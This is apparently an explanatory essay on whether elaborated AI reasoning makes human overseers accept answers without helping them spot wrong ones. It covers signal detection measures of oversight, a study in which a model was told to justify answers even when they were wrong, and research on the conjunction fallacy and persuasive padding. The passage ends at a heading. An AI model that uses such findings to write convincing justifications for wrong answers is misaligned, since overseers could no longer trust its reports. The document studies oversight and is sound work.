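# Does longer AI reasoning persuade human overseers without being more accurate?

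## What is the worry, and how would we know if it were true?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, often produce reasoning along with an answer. This reasoning may be a chain of steps before the answer, a summary of those steps, or a justification after the answer. People who check a model's work read this reasoning to decide whether the answer is right. The worry is that the reasoning persuades them whether or not the answer is correct, and that long, detailed reasoning is the most persuasive. This checking matters because developers train models on people's judgments of their output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) also point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings.

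Suppose someone who did reasonably well in school physics has to mark a model's answer to a question from a hard university entrance exam as "correct" or "incorrect". They can't solve the question themselves. In one version, they see only the answer, "option C". In another, they also see two pages of steps above it, with formulas, substitutions, a double-check and a second derivation that agrees with the first.

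Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran almost exactly this experiment. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each one eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model whose full reasoning anyone can read, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. One group of 25 people saw only the answers, and four other groups of 25 also saw some kind of reasoning.

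### Who does the checking, and what they see

The participants in that study stood in for ordinary users, who decide many times a day whether to accept a model's answer. Ordinary users are one kind of *overseer*, meaning anyone who decides whether a model's output is right or good enough. Raters are overseers who score or compare outputs. Developers use their choices to train later models, so a rater's mistake can affect those models too. Graders mark answers on benchmarks or decide whether an AI agent actually finished its task. Debate judges listen to two advocates, often both models, argue for opposing answers on a subject the advocates know better than the judge does.

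These overseers differ a lot in how much they need the reasoning. A grader with an answer key can ignore it, while a debate judge may have little else to go on. Companies also increasingly use one model to oversee another, an arrangement that *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in code review, content moderation and compliance work.

What overseers see also varies, as a problem from Palod and colleagues' study shows. The task was to find the value of an integral from four options. In its *reasoning trace*, the text it produced before answering, R1 proposes a symmetry trick, applies it, breaks off with "But wait", derives the trick again, integrates by parts, matches the result to option A and then rechecks the conditions for the trick. A second model wrote a *trace summary*, a shorter account of the same text, in under 250 words and left out the doubts and repetitions.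 According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users something like this summary instead of the raw trace.

The researchers produced each *after-the-fact explanation* by giving another model the question and R1's answer and telling it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Right and wrong answers therefore both came with a clean, confident derivation, so the presence of a derivation didn't help readers distinguish them.

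Of the three versions, even the raw trace may not faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer, and Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which it did not. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, suggest a useful distinction between the trace and the form in which users see it. Users can see the same reasoning as a plain chain of steps, as a plan followed by its execution, or as a list of subproblems, and each form may affect them differently.

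### Three claims in one

*Elaboration* here means added length or detail in a claim, an explanation or a trace, whether or not it brings any new evidence. The worry about elaboration is really three claims:

- Elaboration raises acceptance. Overseers say "correct" more often when an answer comes with more reasoning.
- Elaboration does not help overseers tell right answers from wrong ones.
- Elaborated output is itself less accurate than brief output.

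Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, but people often conflate them and treat evidence for one as evidence for all. For example, a mathematician who receives full proofs instead of only theorems may accept more theorems because she can now confirm the good ones. She will also catch more of the bad ones, so her ability to judge improves even as she accepts more. A reader who skips the reasoning is neither helped nor swayed by it.

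The claim about accuracy concerns the model, not how readers react. It could mean that longer reasoning is more likely to contain a mistake, or that it is more likely to end in a wrong answer. Each added step could be false. If a trace has 40 steps, and each is independently right 99% of the time, the chance that all 40 are right is only about 67%. (People often misjudge how probabilities combine. The best-known example is the conjunction fallacy, judging "A and B" more probable than "A" alone.) So a long trace may well contain an error. The final answer can still be right, since some errors do no damage and some of the extra steps may be checks that catch earlier mistakes. The two claims therefore need separate evidence. To test the second, researchers have to compare long and short outputs on questions of similar difficulty, because a hard question may lead to both more steps and more wrong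 answers.

Whether readers are wrong to rely on length depends partly on how length relates to accuracy. If longer reasoning tended to come with right answers, being readier to accept it would be a sensible shortcut. If it tended to come with wrong answers, the same habit would be harmful. If length were unrelated to accuracy, longer reasoning would persuade readers more without being any more likely to be right.

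### Measuring acceptance and discrimination

Testing the two claims about overseers requires measuring how often they accept correct answers (the *hit rate*) and how often they accept wrong ones (the *false acceptance rate*). An experiment that reports only one of these rates, or only the overall share of correct judgments, provides little evidence about the worry.

In an invented example, two groups of people each judge the same 100 answers from a model, 80 right and 20 wrong. The careful group reads closely, while the trusting group accepts nearly everything.

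| | Careful group | Trusting group |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 62 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 5 | 19 |
| Correct judgments (of 100) | 77 | 77 |
| Hit rate | 0.775 | 0.95 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.25 | 0.95 |

Both groups make 77 correct judgments out of 100. But the trusting group accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its verdicts give no information about which answers are right. Its score is high only because most of the answers were right. Of the 95 answers it accepts, 19 are wrong, or 20%, the same share as if it had accepted every answer unread. In the careful group, 5 of the 67 accepted answers are wrong, or about 7%. If half the answers were wrong and both groups kept the same habits, the careful group would still score about 76%, while the trusting group would fall to 50%.

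This is why Palod and colleagues made half of their answers wrong. When a model is nearly always right, people who trust everything look like good judges, and every style of explanation looks harmless. The study's main measure, called false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This measure is intuitive, but it depends on the mix of answers as well as on people's judgment, so the trusting group's score would jump from 20% to 50%.

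Signal detection theory offers a way to measure an overseer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from their willingness to accept answers. The theory assumes that each answer leaves the overseer with a weaker or stronger impression that it is sound. Right answers leave stronger impressions on average, but impressions of both right and wrong answers vary, so they form two overlapping bell curves. The overseer accepts any answer whose impression is above a threshold. *Discrimination* is the distance between the centres of the two curves. *Acceptance bias* is the overseer's general readiness to say "correct", which depends on where the threshold sits. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example from jury research, where instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict but not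 how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates are enough to estimate both quantities:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, measured from the middle in standard deviations (a unit of spread). Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the overseer cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and larger values mean they can do so better. A c of 0 means the overseer leans neither way, a negative c means they lean towards judging answers "correct", and a positive c means they are reluctant to do so.

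For the careful group, z(0.775) is 0.76 and z(0.25) is −0.67, so d' is 1.43 and c is −0.04. For the trusting group, both z values are 1.64, so d' is 0 and c is −1.64. The two groups have identical accuracy but differ in both sensitivity (d') and bias (c).

The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers can't check this with simple yes-or-no judgments, though they can with graded confidence ratings. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite, so researchers have to apply a small correction. Still, Langer and colleagues proposed signal detection theory as a framework for studying human oversight of AI, and other researchers have taken up the idea. The same formulas apply when a language model makes the decision, as in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), where the model decides whether to act.

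### What the measures show in practice

If elaboration makes people more willing to accept answers without giving them good reason to, adding it should lower c, shifting people towards judging answers "correct", and leave d' unchanged or lower. People should accept a larger share of wrong answers, and any rise in the share of right answers they accept should be no more than the lower threshold alone would produce.

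Palod and colleagues' results fit this pattern less neatly than their summary suggests. They conclude that traces and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative". People who saw bare answers accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones, while people who saw the full trace accepted 75.0% and 54.0%. Acceptance therefore rose only for right answers. Discrimination (d') rose from 0.16, which is almost none, to 0.57, which is still poor, and c went from −0.18 to −0.39. The after-the-fact explanation comes closer to the worry, since people who saw it accepted 74.0% of right answers and 58.0% of wrong ones, though d' (0.44) was again higher than for bare answers. Each rate comes from roughly 100 judgments by 25 people and has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the experiment can't settle much alone. It does show that a claim about acceptance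 ("people said 'correct' more often") can be true while the accompanying claim about discrimination is doubtful.

More detailed explanations can also make overseers accept fewer recommendations. Chen and colleagues had five AI overseers judge restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements. The recommendations came with accounts of the checking that ranged from nothing to a detailed walkthrough, and customer reviews that exposed each error were always shown. When the reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, overall accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with a detailed one. The overseers caught practically every error throughout, but the share of correct recommendations they accepted (the hit rate) fell from 61% to 40%. Discrimination stayed roughly level (d' of 2.4 and 2.7), although with almost no errors getting through,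 this estimate depends heavily on the correction for extreme rates. Here the added detail made the overseers more suspicious, which can't be distinguished from gullibility by overall accuracy alone.

More acceptance can sometimes improve people's decisions. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets in which people received AI advice on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and the truth of news headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. When its advice contradicted a person's first judgment, people adopted it in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These rates give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which means that people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and markedly reluctant to accept it. People like this would do better on average if they accepted more advice,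 even if they became no better at judging it. They would also accept more wrong answers, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the invented example, the trusting group accepts 14 more right answers than the careful group and 14 more wrong ones. That is an even trade for film recommendations but not for drug doses, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a right one does good.

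People's own reports of whether the reasoning helped them are a poor guide. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants said in 83% of cases that the after-the-fact explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though a separate model wrote it once the answer was fixed. They said the same of the trace in 56.5% of cases. Lim and colleagues had 50 people work with six formats of reasoning. The formats people preferred, which were built on plans and subproblems, were worse for finding errors than a plain chain of steps. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on flawed reasoning. Their trust ratings and their agreement with the model's answer were strongly correlated (0.82), and higher trust was associated with noticing fewer of the flaws.

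## Does added detail make a claim seem more likely?

Psychologists studied how added detail affects belief decades before language models existed. Their best-known finding, the conjunction fallacy, is the clearest case of added detail making a statement more believable but less likely to be true. The experiments measure how likely a claim seems, so they are relevant to whether detail makes people more willing to accept a claim. They offer little evidence about how detail affects people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, because participants mostly judge claims that have no known answer, such as forecasts.

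People who judge "A and B" more probable than "A" break a rule that holds for any two claims:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

P(A and not B) can't be negative, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Every case of "A and B" is also a case of A, so "it will rain tomorrow and the trains will run late" can't be more probable than "it will rain tomorrow", even if rain often makes trains late.

### The Linda problem

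In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. Tversky and Kahneman wanted to compare the rankings of two statements, that Linda is a bank teller and that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist. The other six made this comparison less obvious or checked the description.

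Among undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller as more likely than the bank teller. So did 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics. Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice the overlap and apply the rule. When people didn't, the researchers tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make the overlap plain.

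| Version of the problem | Share who favoured the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|
| Rank eight statements | 89% |
| Choose between the two statements alone | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 82% |
| Same scale, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 56% |
| Nine-point scale, graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

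Even a written explanation of the rule did not convince most people. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments, one that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller and the other that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. 65% of the students found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

That preference fits Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation. They argue that when people judge a probability, they rely on an effortless impression of how well the outcome matches the person or process in question, which they call *representativeness*. Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" improves the match with Linda, even though fewer women fit both labels. A separate group of students ranked the same statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each category, and their average ranking was almost identical to the ranking by probability (a correlation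 of 0.98).

Traits that seem representative of a group are often common in it, so judging likelihood by representativeness is a useful shortcut, but the more representative trait is sometimes the less common one. In one test, 65% of students said that being divorced more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic. In another group, 83% said that more Hollywood actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that often.

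Expertise in the subject didn't prevent this error either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors short case descriptions, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such a patient, while shortness of breath is typical. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the combination of the unusual symptom and a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

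### A cause makes an event easier to believe

The Linda problem depends on a stereotype, but a detail can also persuade by explaining how something might come about. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in the same year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the pull of a few very high answers.)

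Students showed a milder version of the effect when judging a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America. They gave the flood a 2.2% chance, but gave a flood of that size following a Californian earthquake a 3.1% chance. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred. A break in relations would be fairly likely after an invasion, and this raises their estimate for the whole story. Similarly, they write that a lawyer who guesses at a motive may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, although each guess can only lower the probability that the whole account is true.

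Each forecaster saw only one version. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody could therefore have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension but no invasion". But the mention of Poland also reminded forecasters of one way relations could collapse, and anyone who had overlooked it would have had good reason to raise their estimate. The two groups' estimates are still inconsistent, but part of the mistake may be that the group asked only about a suspension estimated too low.

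### Listing the parts of an event

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, turned this kind of reminder into a general account of probability judgment. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability of one description against a rival is its share of their combined support:

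judged P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

*Unpacking* a description means listing its parts or the ways it could happen. This usually raises its support, because people think of possibilities they had missed and give more weight to the ones listed. If A and B each have a support of 3, people judge A to be 50% likely. If a more detailed description raises A's support to 4.5, they judge it to be 60% likely, although A is still the same event. Unpacking B instead lowers A's judged probability.

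The standard example is about causes of death. One group of participants put the probability of death from a natural cause in the United States at 58%. Another group judged the components separately, giving 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for all other natural causes. These estimates add up to 73%, even though the three components cover exactly the same deaths as "natural cause".

Unpacking differs from the conjunction fallacy because it doesn't change which event is being judged. "Feminist bank teller" describes a narrower event than "bank teller", so it can't be more probable. But "cancer, heart attack or another natural cause" describes the same event as "natural cause". The estimates of 58% and 73% can't both be right, but the gap between them doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The longer list may have corrected an underestimate.

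The 73% is the sum of separate answers, so nobody in that comparison judged a longer description either. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, tested whether a single description becomes more believable when it includes a list. For instance, they compared the probability that a businessman deals with "a European country" with the probability that he deals with "England, France, or some other European country". Listing typical examples made no difference, but listing untypical ones led people to judge the event *less* probable.

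Sloman and colleagues' explanation is that people already think of typical members when they hear a category's name, so listing those members adds nothing, while listing odd ones draws attention to weak cases. In a similar experiment, students judged death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less probable than death from "a natural cause". Support theory, as Tversky and Koehler formulated it, can't explain these results. The results are also closer than the 73% figure to the situation of an overseer, who reads one text of a certain length.

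### Are people answering a different question?

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that most people who choose the feminist bank teller are making a sensible guess about what the experimenter means, not an error. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the description of Linda is useless for comparing the two statements, since the shorter one can't be less probable, whoever Linda is. People normally expect a speaker to tell them things for a reason, so they look for an everyday meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant, such as "plausible" or "credible".

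Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested this by asking 18 students in Munich to rank the statements and then explain the word "probability" to an imaginary foreigner. Fifteen of the 18 broke the rule. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". The researchers then instead described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers, and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. None of the 20 participants in one study and 3 of the 23 in another broke the rule.

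Tversky and Kahneman had already found that asking for counts reduces the error, but they thought this was because people who picture individual cases can see that one group contains the other. To separate the two explanations, Hertwig and Gigerenzer kept the 200 women but asked for the "probability" that one of them, picked at random, was a bank teller, and the "probability" that she was a feminist bank teller. This time 67% of participants made the error. The word "probability" therefore seems to cause much of it. Some of the remaining difference comes from the form of the answer, since people make the error about 30 percentage points less often when they give numerical estimates than when they rank the options.

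This explanation is harder to apply to bets, which pay out only if the statement is true, whatever the bettor takes "probable" to mean. More than half of Tversky and Kahneman's participants still preferred the bet on the feminist bank teller. In another problem, students could win $25 if a sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green and two red faces. Green-red-green-red-red-red contains the shorter sequence red-green-red-red-red, so it can never win when the shorter one loses. Yet 65% of those who played for real money chose the longer sequence, which has a higher proportion of green, the die's more common colour. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that betting cut the error in the Linda problem by about a third, and that people may have thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds in any order.

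A related objection is that, next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", the words "bank teller" may suggest "bank teller and *not* a feminist". Hertwig and Gigerenzer reviewed attempts to measure this and concluded that between 20% and 50% of participants read it that way. In one of the studies they describe, by Don Dulany and Denis Hilton, 32 of 61 people ranked the feminist bank teller higher. Half of those 32 had read something about feminism into "bank teller", so 26% of the whole group broke the rule on its strict reading. The objection doesn't apply to most of the doctors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of them how they had understood a single symptom, 60 said they took it to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one.

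These objections are a better defense of people's rationality than of their judgments. An overseer who judges whether an answer is plausible, when the task is to decide whether it is correct, may be following ordinary habits of conversation but will still accept plausible wrong answers.

### The adversarial collaboration

In 1996, Kahneman and Tversky answered the point about frequencies by giving the two descriptions to separate groups. Even when estimating counts, participants gave a higher average for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers". Hertwig objected that "and" can join two groups, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", so some participants may have been counting everyone who was a bank teller or a feminist. When he tried a clearer phrase in Munich, the effect vanished. Out of 1,000 women like Linda, the average estimate was 132 for bank tellers, 337 for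 "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for bank tellers "who are active in the feminist movement".

Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three of the experiments. The crucial phrase was "bank tellers and are feminists", which is awkward but hard to read as "bank tellers or feminists". Kahneman predicted that this phrase would still raise estimates, and Hertwig that it wouldn't. Each participant judged only one of the descriptions below. The experiments differed in how many unrelated categories, such as schoolteachers, participants judged alongside it.

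| Average estimate out of 100 women like Linda | One unrelated category | No unrelated category | Five unrelated categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held when people also judged unrelated categories, and Hertwig's held when they didn't, a result neither had expected. They agreed that unrelated categories make people compare, and that comparison encourages the effect, but disagreed about why. Kahneman thought people read a description more carefully when they saw it alone, and so noticed the restriction. Hertwig pointed out that the five unrelated categories had mainly lowered the estimate for bank tellers, while barely changing the one for "and are". Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one factor, and Kahneman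 accepted that some conditions override representativeness.

Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, with 1,032 people recruited online. They used the version with no unrelated categories, in which "and are" had previously shown no effect, and this time found one. The averages were 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 with "and" and 19.6 with "and are", a rise of about half a standard deviation for both phrases. This makes the ambiguity of "and" an unlikely explanation for the Linda result. Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson reached a similar conclusion by checking how their own participants understood the word. Most took it to mean "both", and those people still made the error.

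The same replication found no effect for a second character from the 2001 experiments, James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family. Participants estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like James were Republicans and that about 15 were both Republicans and artists.

Hertwig also objects more broadly to comparing separate groups, because each description can bring its own standard of comparison to mind. He cites an absurd result from Michael Birnbaum, in which one group rated 9 as larger than another group rated 221, because people compare 9 with other small numbers and 221 with other large ones. Tversky and Kahneman consider separate groups more realistic, since people outside the laboratory rarely see a claim next to a version of itself with a detail removed. Overseers usually don't see such pairs either.

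### Judging support instead of probability

Tentori and colleagues have also proposed a different explanation of the error itself. They suggest that people report how strongly the evidence supports a statement, meaning how much it raises the statement's probability, rather than how probable the statement is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of women Linda's age are bank tellers and 0.2% are feminist bank tellers. Among women who fit Linda's description, suppose the figures are 0.7% and 0.5%. The description then lowers the chance that she is a bank teller and more than doubles the chance that she is a feminist bank teller. It is evidence for the longer statement and against the shorter one, but the shorter one is still more likely to be true.

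This explanation differs from the idea that people average the probabilities of the parts. Linda almost certainly owns an umbrella, so if people average, "Linda is a bank teller and owns an umbrella" should seem much more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". If people judge support, adding the umbrella should make little difference, because Linda's description gives no particular support to owning one. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the description and called Linda only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule. That result fits the idea of support, but it fits representativeness equally well.

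Tversky and Kahneman had rejected an explanation similar to this one, in which people judge how probable the evidence would be if the statement were true. As a counterexample, they used a 1980 problem that asked 93 people to suppose that Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, reached the 1981 final. 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. The rejected explanation would require people to judge how probable it was that Borg reached the final given how the final went, which is not a sensible question. An explanation based on support can account for this result if the evidence includes what people already knew about Borg, since his record strongly suggested that he would win.

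### When the effect is large, small or reversed

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, and they warn that the error rates don't show how common it is in ordinary judgment. The differences in error rates between problems are more informative than the 80% or 90% rate on any one problem.

The effect is largest when a detail that fits very well is added to a claim that seemed unlikely. Linda meets this condition better than James does. Chandrashekar and colleagues' participants thought that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists and only 10 were bank tellers, while the figures for James were 36 artists and 18 Republicans. The effect is also larger when the two parts are linked. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. They found that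 58% of people chose the longer statement, but 29% did when the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men. A detail that clashes with the rest of the claim doesn't make it seem more likely. People thought it less probable that a man called Bill "is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" than either part alone.

Small prompts to think about groups can shrink the effect considerably. In another version of the health survey, 65% of participants gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. The share fell to 31% when participants first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when they gave counts out of 100 men, and to 11% when they did both. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found that asking for counts was just as effective on the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman had tried a written argument, a bet and a "whether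 or not" wording on that problem, but these were much less effective, and a majority still favored the feminist bank teller in each case.

Added detail can also make an event seem less likely, even when none of it is untypical. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which more detailed descriptions often had this effect, especially when people would have thought of the details anyway. The longer descriptions were harder to take in, and people treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable. A long explanation can therefore contain many details that could raise belief by bringing new possibilities to mind, along with many familiar ones that may only make it harder to read.

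## Are longer explanations more convincing than short ones?

Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" changes the claim. Overseers usually judge a fixed claim, such as "the answer is option C", with varying amounts of argument for it. More argument doesn't make option C less probable, and good arguments should make people more confident in it. An experiment on length therefore has to add material that gives no real reason to believe the claim and check whether people believe it more anyway. Psychologists have tried this with weak arguments, padding, irrelevant brain science and reasons with almost no content.

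### More arguments or better arguments

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo varied how many arguments a message contained and how good they were. Readers with little personal stake in the issue agreed more when the message had nine arguments instead of three. For readers with a lot at stake, the quality of the arguments mattered more. *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) attributes the effect of number to a learned rule that "length implies strength". If the strong cases people meet tend to be long and detailed, length is a reasonable clue, and readers can see it at a glance, whereas they have to read carefully to spot a weak argument.

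Like length, a source's expertise can serve as a shortcut for judging an argument. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the expertise of the source instead of the number of arguments. Expertise influenced people more than argument quality did when the issue mattered little to them, but less when it mattered a lot.

These studies define "quality" oddly, though. Petty and Cacioppo called a message strong if people who were told to think about it had mostly favorable thoughts. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) criticizes this definition. The definition makes the result hard to contradict, because if "strong" arguments failed to persuade careful readers, researchers could conclude that the arguments hadn't been strong.

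In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken separated how desirable a policy's promised effects were from how probable the arguments made them seem. Texts that promised more desirable effects were more persuasive, but an outcome's desirability isn't evidence that it will happen. So the 1984 result shows that people with something at stake pay more attention to content, not that they are better at telling true claims from false ones.

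### Padding and irrelevant neuroscience

Studies of circular explanations use a stricter standard of quality, since a circular explanation is bad whatever readers think of it. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one only repeated that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans trace the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which adds nothing to either explanation.

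The participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones, but the neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations. It didn't raise the experts' ratings of the bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of the good ones.

The neuroscience also made every explanation longer, so length alone might have produced the effect. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested this by padding the plain explanations with superfluous psychological wording and trimming the neuroscience ones. Its 381 participants each rated four explanations on a scale from −3 to +3.

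| | Average rating | |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Long: 0.34 | Short: 0.12 |
| Neuroscience | With: 0.34 | Without: 0.11 |
| Quality | Good: 0.58 | Bad: −0.13 |

Length and neuroscience content had separate effects on ratings. The two effects were about the same size, each roughly a third of the effect of quality. Weisberg and colleagues report no interaction between length and quality, so padding seems to have raised ratings of both good and bad explanations. An overseer influenced in the same way would be slightly more likely to accept both kinds when they are longer, but no better or worse at telling them apart.

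The content of the extra words matters too. Weisberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Diego Fernandez-Duque and others in which superfluous neuroscience raised ratings but superfluous social psychology did not. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) suggested that people like explanations that mention smaller parts or more fundamental processes, such as hormones in an account of why lizards bob their heads. They kept explanations of the same finding within four words of each other in length. The 259 participants gave explanations with irrelevant detail of this kind an average rating of 1.26, and the others 1.04. The difference appeared in five of the six sciences tested and reversed in the sixth, social science.

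Later attempts to repeat that result have mostly failed. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that used similar, sometimes identical, materials and didn't find the effect. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry on *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, lists another failure, by Boyce and colleagues (2023). That replication also didn't find a significant difference between good and bad explanations, so it may have been too weak a test.

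The neuroscience effect has held up better. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) found it again in an online study of 430 people, mainly among those with less expertise. The paper's classroom data are less supportive. Over 14 years, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2, and the good explanation scored 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it.

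Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which pooled 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild effect overall. The effect was larger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was than when they rated how convincing it was or gave a jury verdict. This makes it risky to apply the ratings studies to overseers, whose task isn't to rate how much they like an explanation.

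### Reasons with no content

A much more famous experiment did measure decisions. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York. An experimenter asked to go ahead of each person and either gave no reason, said "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier, or said "because I'm in a rush". The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if they had more.

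| People who agreed | No reason | "I have to make copies" | "I'm in a rush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favor | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favor | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz concluded that when little is at stake, people respond to the form of a request and hardly notice whether the reason makes sense, but that they start to consider the reason when the favor is larger. This resembles Petty and Cacioppo's finding about involvement. However, the whole effect of the empty reason was that five more people said yes.

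In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman reanalyzed the figures. For small favors, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. The theory also requires the effect to be larger for small favors than for large ones. That difference is also 33 points, but its standard error is 19, so it could easily be due to chance.

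Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, used the same photocopier set-up and found that people did listen to the reason, complying less often with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick". Two more of her studies, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to reproduce the original result. Her conditions and wording differed from the original ones, and Langer and her co-authors replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the popular version, in which any reason works as well as a good one.

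The photocopier experiment is poor evidence that people judge longer explanations to be better, although researchers who study explanations, including Hopkins and colleagues, have cited it for that claim. The empty reason was one word longer than the real one but worked no better, and people can let a stranger use a photocopier without believing anything the stranger has said.

### How explaining a claim raises belief in it

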